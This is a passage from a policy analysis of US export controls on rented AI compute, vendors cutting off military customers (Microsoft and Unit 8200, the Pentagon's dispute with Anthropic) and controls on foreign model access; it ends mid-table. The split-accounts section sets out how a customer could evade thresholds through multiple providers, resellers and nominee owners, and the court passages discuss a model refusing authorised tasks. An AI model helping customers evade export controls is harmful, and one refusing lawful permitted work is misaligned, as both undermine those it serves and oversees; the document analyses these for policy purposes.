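BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone sending AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Restricted-country companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry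 and Security, 2026) focuses mainly on misuse by states, and the dangers it lists include better weapons of mass destruction, cyber espionage and disinformation.

The test applies to the data centre, not just to the chips that the Chinese customer will use. Once a data centre crosses the threshold, further AI chips sent there need a licence even if they are for another customer, such as a German hospital. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted-country companies from the rest.

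BIS will review applications case by case. If the same Chinese company tried to buy the chips outright, BIS would start from a presumption of denial for most of them, so the new rule is more lenient towards renting than towards buying. BIS has not explained what it will look for in an application, so it is unclear how much more lenient the rule is.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. Section 744.24 therefore does not limit how much computing power a Chinese company can rent in Virginia, though American investigators can demand records more easily from a data centre there than from one in Johor.

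### What 12 million TPP buys

One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 chips. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, and 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 is about 222. The National Law Review made similar calculations for several chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
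| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia also sells the B300 in racks of 72, and a data centre would pass the threshold with its fourth rack.

Earlier limits were looser. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and in May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 758 of them use only about half a megawatt, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

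A customer just below the limit has far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train an advanced model. It could still train a small military model or run an open-weight model that someone else trained. The number of chips allowed will shrink as chips improve, unless BIS raises the limit.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between "linked data centers", because BIS adds up their capacity. These are sites networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A company that gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two linked sites is providing about 15.8 million TPP and needs a licence for its next delivery of chips.

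### What a chip seller has to ask

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of that use. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller has to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to catch Chinese companies that restructure or spin off a foreign business to keep renting.

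A data centre may refuse to provide this information about its customers, perhaps because its contracts promise confidentiality. BIS then presumes that the seller has knowledge, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping anything.

The checks also have to go beyond the direct customer. According to Holland & Knight, the rule applies when a data centre serves a company from an unrestricted country that trains models for, or supplies them to, a company from a restricted country. The rule would cover a Singapore start-up that rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The chip seller has to learn about the Shanghai client from the data centre, which has to learn about it from the start-up.

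A lawful installation can also come to need a licence later. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier shipping chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

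### Existing customers and recommender systems

Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define a significant volume for this purpose, but A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume that it includes anything above 12 million TPP (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

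It is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision on day 91, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out. An operator that wants each new generation of chips has good reason to comply anyway, but the threat is weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services and content. Online shops and social media companies use them heavily, and BIS does not think they pose the same danger. The exception covers computing power used only for such systems and requires a report to BIS. It excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

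The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Unless the operator checks what the chips are doing, it has only the customer's word that the exception applies. A Chinese social media company that also develops AI models would have an obvious use for spare capacity.

### Country licences and the Emirates

The same rule created the country licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which apply however the data centre plans to use the chips. According to a second National Law Review article (2026), when deciding on a buyer's application, BIS will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much its government helps BIS with enforcement.

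Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need these country licences. Their suppliers instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore receive chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. Both are still subject to section 744.24, in which WilmerHale found no exception for American operators.

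Law firms differ on how the rule treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The rule's summary names only the five countries above. Holland & Knight reports a new licence requirement for the UAE as well, while *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* says the rule preserves the UAE's existing favourable treatment.

The July 2026 changes reconcile these accounts. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE out of two restricted country groups and into a favoured one. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS gave the country's status as a major American defence partner as one reason. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS also named companies and organisations there that could receive advanced chips without a licence.

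When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement in November, it went back to a list based on country groups. The UAE was no longer in any group on that list, so without a special provision, sales to its unlisted buyers would not have needed a licence. BIS added the UAE by name, but required a licence only where the July rule already did. A&O Shearman reports a presumption of approval for these applications.

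Most shipments to the UAE still need a licence, which BIS expects to grant. A shipment does not need one if the recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Even an approved company needs a licence under section 744.24 if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, because the July privileges do not override restrictions on how chips are used.

### Whether BIS had the power

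BIS had long held that its rules did not cover selling computing power. It gave that advice in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to AI chips through cloud services. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. That is fair evidence but not conclusive, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

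In the rule, BIS also claims that some of these rentals were never legal. It now reads the words "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule to include chips exported on behalf of a company from a restricted country. That covers chips the company paid for and chips in a data centre where it was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

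The older requirement and section 744.24 apply to different customers. A Chinese company that rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre uses 60% of its capacity, but has access to far less than 12 million TPP. A company that rents 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a larger one uses only 10% of its capacity, but has access to about 158 million TPP. Under BIS's interpretation, the first arrangement could have been illegal since 2023, while the second became subject to control only in November 2026.

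Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS can respond that its old advice concerned the sale of a service, whereas the 2023 rule concerns the earlier shipment of chips to the data centre. The distinction is real, but BIS did not explain it for three years, while companies built data centres for Chinese customers and the government talked about a gap in the law. A company that thought it was acting lawfully must now decide whether to report conduct that a court might not consider a violation.

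BIS has a stronger legal case for regulating future shipments than for its requirement covering chips already installed. It has always regulated what buyers may do with exported goods, and section 744.24 adds one more prohibited use. For installed chips, BIS can point out that its regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use, but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. If a court decided that BIS was regulating the service itself, the old advice and the unpassed bill would both weaken its case.

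### What a cloud provider can observe

Whatever the courts decide, the rule works only if data centres can find out who their customers are and how much computing power they use. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring providers to find this out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banks, which have to establish who their clients are. In their view, controls on rented computing power can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much each customer receives. They wanted a threshold that would cover customers developing frontier AI and exempt the rest.

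*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that a provider can use its existing records to tell what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it has used, without reading the customer's data. Job types include training a large model and inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests.

The amount is simple to estimate from a bill. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second:

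5,000 × 989 trillion × 5.2 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Real jobs do not keep chips at full speed. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum, the customer would have used about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider can work out this total without seeing the model.

A provider's network traffic and electricity use can help it tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, which is called inference. Training a large model usually occupies a large block of chips for weeks, and the chips exchange data almost constantly. Inference can run on many small groups of chips that exchange little data with one another, and the load tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. But the provider cannot tell from these patterns whether a model will translate documents or select targets for an air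 force.

Identity and payment records give a provider some of the information it cannot get from the machines. A provider can ask for company registration papers, the owners' names and the intended use, then check whether the same company pays the bill. For example, payments from a parent company in Shenzhen would largely reveal who is behind a Singapore start-up.

### Split accounts and intermediaries

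This information is less reliable when the customer has something to hide. A customer that wants to stay below the threshold can split its work among several providers. If it rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, it has 7,000 chips, but each company provides only about 11.1 million TPP and may see nothing wrong. The sites might count as linked if the customer connected them to train one model, but the providers would not necessarily know about each other.

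Chips spread across ten sites exchange data more slowly than chips at one site, so splitting work among providers suits inference or a series of small training jobs better than one very large job. Splitting also weakens the evidence from usage patterns, because each provider sees only part of the work.

Several accounts at one provider are easier to link, since they may share an owner, a bank account or a login pattern. But a careful customer can use different nominee owners and bank accounts. The provider would then have to notice that apparently unrelated companies were using their rented chips as one cluster.

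An intermediary can hide more than a split account can. Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents 5,000 chips and passes 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The data centre's operator sees a Singapore company with local directors that pays on time from a local bank. The volume looks normal for a reseller, and the developer's work is mixed with that of other customers. The rule covers this arrangement, but the operator has to rely on the reseller to reveal it.

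Some data-centre owners provide only the building, electricity and cooling, while a tenant owns the chips and rents them out. These landlords can measure the power they supply but may never learn the users' names. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

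Providers could catch more of these customers if they compared records, or if a government did it for them. The monthly reports for the five countries will not serve this purpose, because they cover chip shipments to American-owned companies and not rentals. A broader system would also collect commercially sensitive information about many innocent customers, whose governments might not want Americans to have it.

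The rule largely does not cover misuse by non-state actors. A criminal group that rents eight chips uses far less than 12 million TPP, and if it operates through a company in Spain, it is not a restricted-country customer however much it rents. Identity checks might deter the group or help the police afterwards, but the provider would have to make them voluntarily or under another law.

### The first weeks

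By early December the clearest effect was extra work for suppliers. Chip and server sellers had to start collecting information about their customers' customers, and operators had to check who owned their customers. Operators must still do these checks even though Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its location software.

Shortly before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use, The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysia could compare the two figures. A site that has declared 10,000 H100s but uses only enough electricity for 1,000 has either left most of them idle or sent them elsewhere. Electricity bills do not identify tenants, so Malaysia would need separate customer checks to help enforce section 744.24.

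Host governments have reasons to do more to prevent evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that tolerate it, and those countries could face penalties such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export rules. This threat gives Washington some influence in places where US inspectors have little authority, but Malaysia and its neighbours would lose income by turning away Chinese tenants.

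Operators with large Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence, reduce what they provide or end the service. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change the threshold or the exception for recommender systems.

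## When a vendor cuts off a foreign government

The November rule on rented computing power lets the army of any unrestricted country rent as much as a vendor will sell it. The main limit may be the vendor's own terms of use.

To enforce those terms against a state, a vendor needs a clause that forbids the conduct and evidence that the customer has broken it. Its managers then have to decide whether to act, which services to shut off and how much warning to give. Meanwhile, the customer can dispute the finding, change what it does or move its data to a competitor. Microsoft went through this process with the Israeli military in 2025.

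### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold Azure, its cloud service, to the Israeli Ministry of Defense under its standard terms. According to Microsoft's (2025) statement on Israel and Gaza, these terms require human oversight of AI and prohibit uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law forbids. The prohibition on harm is hard to apply to an army, which harms people lawfully as well as unlawfully. The terms' narrower ban on mass surveillance of civilians proved more useful.

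By early 2025, employees and reporters were asking whether Azure was helping Israel attack civilians in Gaza. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May it said it had found no evidence that its products had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, traced the project to a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander. The project allowed officers to collect, replay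 and analyse the calls of an entire population. Sources in the unit recalled an internal slogan, "a million calls an hour".

According to the sources, the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. That is enough for about 278 million hours of calls at the standard digital telephone rate of 64 kilobits per second. Leaked company documents put all Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). It is unclear how much of that belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

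In the most serious allegation, intelligence sources told reporters that officers had used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, the military transcribed and translated the material, then cross-checked it with its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft has not confirmed this part of the reporting.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The investigators read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage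 in the Netherlands and of AI services. His wording was careful because such records can show that a customer stored an enormous amount of data, but not whether the data was phone calls.

On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services that one unit used. Microsoft had told Israeli officials the week before. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

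Much of the relationship continued. Microsoft kept up its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the ministry kept its licences for Office and Windows. When Microsoft published its final summary in June 2026, it was still providing the ministry with Azure and AI services, including translation.

Microsoft took away Unit 8200's tools for storing and processing calls on Azure, but the unit had probably already removed its archive of calls. It appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about seven weeks before Smith announced the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment, and no one has publicly confirmed where the data went.

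Microsoft could have preserved the evidence by freezing the account as soon as the report appeared. But that would have meant cutting off a government based on a newspaper article, three months after Microsoft's own review had found no problem. A vendor that did this regularly would soon lose government customers who had done nothing wrong.

Part of the problem may have been inside Microsoft. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. Headquarters had examined whether the Israeli office was open enough about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several other managers also left, and Microsoft France took over the office.

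Microsoft has since promised to scrutinize national security contracts more closely before signing them, to review how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries, and to let employees report misuse anonymously. Clearances matter because they can oblige employees to keep a government's secrets from their own managers. The three changes seem well chosen because none of them requires Microsoft to read customers' files.

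### A company's choice and a government's order

Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell to whom. He did not cite an order from any government. Microsoft could therefore act against the military of an American ally over conduct that Washington had not prohibited, and it needed only to conclude that the customer had broken a contract.

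Such a decision is weak because it applies to only one company. If the American government had banned these services, Amazon would have had to refuse the data too. The Iranian banks that lost access to SWIFT could not move their accounts to an equally good American competitor. A company must also obey a government order or face a penalty, even if it considers the sanction unjust or thinks it will hurt civilians.

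A customer can prepare for either kind of cut-off by negotiating its own contract. Microsoft worked for the Israeli ministry under standard terms, while Google and Amazon have a dedicated agreement with Israel called Project Nimbus. The Decoder, drawing on Globes, reports that under Nimbus the two companies committed to building data centres in Israel to keep government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach.

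Unit 8200's archive was in the European Union, and Globes reported that Microsoft was worried about legal and regulatory risks in Europe if Israeli units had broken its terms. A vendor faces less of that pressure when the servers are in the customer's own country. It may still be able to disable an account remotely, but its building and staff there are subject to the customer's laws. A government with a dedicated contract can also negotiate when the vendor may suspend service, which a customer on standard terms normally cannot do.

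### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A vendor's home government can also push it to remove limits on use. The leading case concerns the American military's own use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It affects foreign customers because it tests whether an American company can safely enforce its terms on any military.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version with looser terms than the commercial one. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the Claude Gov terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control.

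In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

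Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If he didn't, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

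The Pentagon normally applies this label to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label let the department not only cancel its own contracts with Anthropic but also stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the military.

Hegseth's main objection was that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave a broader version on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which are what much of the defence industry does. His complaint does not match the facts the California court treated as undisputed, which were that the two sides still disagreed about only two restrictions. But the concern about dependence is reasonable, because an army that builds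 a model into its operations needs to know that the model will not refuse a lawful order.

Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon knew about the limits when it bought the product and could have bought another. The department had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department also did not seem to fear sabotage afterwards. It kept negotiating a contract immediately after the designation, and it used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks had collapsed, according to CNBC.

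### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws to make the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising official policy, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused one of the two laws, section 3252.

By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the government was left with little more than a claim that it could not trust the company. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers had also narrowed what the designation meant, saying it would not stop contractors from using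 Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary.

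Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. The court also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had fixed those problems. One of the government's examples came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov.

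Under the majority's argument, any developer could be labeled a supply-chain risk once it declines a use the Pentagon wants, because every developer trains its model and can change the next version. Anthropic differs in having announced its limits in advance. A supplier that hid its reservations would be less likely to receive the label, even though it would be more dangerous to the military.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before the legally required review, and that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly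 important legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in their military work. The appeals ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products.

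### Do the terms restrain armies?

Lawfare argued after the Microsoft decision that technology companies can now limit state surveillance in practice, because governments depend on them so heavily. Microsoft acted without waiting for a court or a treaty. Other vendors could do the same only when they find out about a customer's misuse.

Microsoft learned of the misuse from The Guardian's reporting. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026) criticises the company's human rights checks for failing to find the misuse. Vendors that rely on journalists will mostly catch armies whose members talk to the press, and might never catch an intelligence agency in a closed dictatorship.

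Still, Microsoft needed only about six weeks to find supporting evidence in its own business records once it knew what to look for. It could search for similar patterns without a newspaper's help, for example by asking why a military unit needs thousands of terabytes of storage abroad. Routine checks like this would produce leads, although they might not distinguish a large archive of drone footage from an archive of phone calls. Reading customers' files would show what they contained, but few governments would stay with a vendor that did so.

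Vendors have a financial reason not to look very hard for misuse, because a defence ministry is a large customer and finding a breach means losing revenue. But commercial pressure can also favour enforcement, as it did at Microsoft, where employees and investors were protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. Anthropic refused the Pentagon even though it expected to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. It could perhaps afford the loss, since it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.01% of that value. A smaller company that depended on defence work would find it much harder to refuse.

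Even a vendor determined to cut off a government may only send it to another supplier. Israeli defence units have moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, according to Globes. In June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But since January, Hegseth had required every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit any lawful use, so a replacement supplier would have to accept the condition that Anthropic refused.

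Switching suppliers can take months. Unit 8200 apparently moved its archive within days, but the Pentagon was still testing replacements more than three months after Trump's order. Stored files are easy to copy to a competitor, whereas software built around a particular model has to be adapted and tested again. A cut-off can therefore delay a military that depends on one model, though probably not for long if several competitors sell models of similar quality.

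The hardest cases are systems the vendor cannot see into at all. Armies keep their most sensitive work on isolated networks, and some of these are "air-gapped", meaning that they have no connection to the outside. What a vendor can do depends on where its product runs:

| Where the product runs | What the vendor can see | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centre, as with Azure storage | Volumes, services and payments, but not content unless it breaks its privacy promise | The service itself, immediately |
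| The customer's own servers, as with much Microsoft software | Usually nothing | Updates, support and new licences |
| A separate platform for government work, as with Claude Gov | No direct view of how the customer uses it | Later versions of the model |

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Claude Gov scores requests for risk, but it cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a leak, as Microsoft did.

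One control that still works on an isolated network is training the model, before delivery, to refuse certain tasks. This is what worried the appeals court. It is also imprecise, because a model on a closed network often lacks the information to distinguish a request to plan a lawful strike from a request to plan an unlawful one. Withholding later versions is slower but more precise, because the developer can first consider what it has learned about the customer. It would matter most to an army that wanted to keep up with the best models.

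Cutoffs can be selective. Microsoft disabled one unit's services after a newspaper embarrassed the company, but continued selling to the same ministry. The digital-rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon to ask how they were meeting their own human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer. The terms can be selective too. Anthropic's surveillance clause protected Americans, so it would not have covered a programme like Unit 8200's, which targeted Palestinians.

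Partial enforcement can be defended, because ending every contract with the Israeli ministry would also have withdrawn cybersecurity services that protect civilians. Microsoft had already been selective after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when it approved some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help to rescue hostages and denied others. But a vendor that wants its choices to be seen as principled has to publish its reasons and apply them to customers that no newspaper has investigated. Microsoft's summary does not name the unit or the services that the company disabled, so outsiders cannot check whether it would treat another army the same way.

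## Controlling foreign access to a model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can deliver the model to a foreign user in three ways. It can run the model itself and sell access over the internet, sell access through a cloud company, or install the weights on the customer's own machines. The choice among these determines who can stop misuse and how much a government can achieve by ordering the developer to act.

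### Three routes to a foreign user

A developer that runs a model on its own service controls every step. Anthropic checks requests to its Claude Fable models with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. It can change a classifier on its servers for every user. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, an older model called Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, although some customers disliked this.

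When a developer offers its model through a cloud company, the two divide control over its use in ways that vary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can get that model from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as from Anthropic. Google Cloud has two versions of the model's faster mode, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google, while Anthropic hosts the version on Microsoft Foundry. The cloud company usually knows who pays the bill. If it also runs the model, the developer may depend on it to provide usage records and install new safeguards.

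A customer with the weights on its own machines has most of the control over how the model is used. Before delivery, the developer can train the model to refuse certain tasks, as it can with a model for an army's isolated network. It can also withhold later versions. It could encrypt the weights so that they run only on sealed hardware with a regularly renewed key, but the customer would then depend on the developer for that key, and many customers install the weights to avoid such dependence.

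| Route | Who filters requests | Who sees the logs | Who updates safeguards | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Partner's cloud | Developer or partner, depending on who runs the model | Partner, developer or both, depending on the contract | Developer writes them, and the partner may have to install them | Either company |
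| Weights on the customer's premises | Customer | Customer | Customer decides whether to install them | Customer, unless the weights need a renewed key |

### The weights control that BIS never enforced

In January 2025 BIS tried to control where developers could send weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that figure would take about 50,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% of their maximum speed.

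The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could support states' military and intelligence work and could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. BIS chose training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS feared evasion through foreign subsidiaries even more for model weights than for chips, because anyone who has copied a file can send it anywhere immediately.

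The rule required a licence to send these weights to any country, but it had large exceptions. Developers headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could send weights almost anywhere without a licence, as long as the recipient stored them securely and was not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A developer headquartered in Poland or Singapore could not use this exception. If it applied for a licence, BIS would presume approval for weights going to the 18 allies and denial for weights going anywhere else.

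Open-weight models were exempt, however much compute their developers had used. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The second exemption made sense as trade policy, since a foreign buyer who was denied a closed model could download a better open-weight one. But it meant that a single powerful open-weight release, perhaps from China, would end controls on many American models without making any of them less dangerous.

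BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn thought this foreign direct product rule would cover nearly all closed models, but doubted that foreign developers would hear about it or accept it.

Even if fully enforced, 4E091 would have had little effect on hosted access, because it controlled the movement of weights. When a model on a server in Virginia answers a question from Beijing, the developer sends the answer but not the weights. The control mattered more for weights on a customer's premises and for partner clouds with servers abroad.

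BIS never enforced 4E091, its classification for model weights. In November 2026 it removed both the classification and its claim over models trained abroad, as Holland & Knight reported. The rule that removed them contains no equivalent classification.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

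Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring government permission before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A National Law Review (2026) article described the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

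Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

An email address, a payment card and an internet address do not show a person's nationality. Checking every account holder's passport would have taken time and would still have missed many users. Suppose a software company in Ohio sends its customers' questions to Fable 5 through a single account. Anthropic can identify the company, but not a Brazilian customer who typed one of them. The National Law Review article warned that this kind of indirect use could count as access by a foreign national, and advised companies to look for it in internal tools, customer-facing systems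 and autonomous agents.

### Nationality, location and ownership

The June order used nationality to decide who could use a model. A supplier can instead check where the user is or who owns the customer, and the three tests can give very different results for the same company.

Suppose a robotics company in Munich has an ultimate parent in Shenzhen. The company has 200 employees, with 120 in Munich, 50 in Boston and 30 in Shanghai. Five of the employees in Munich, 30 in Boston and two in Shanghai are Americans. The table shows how many employees could use a model under a ban on foreign nationals, a ban on users in China and a ban on companies with a Chinese ultimate parent.

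| Office | Employees | Allowed by nationality | Allowed by location | Allowed by ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 120 | 5 | 120 | 0 |
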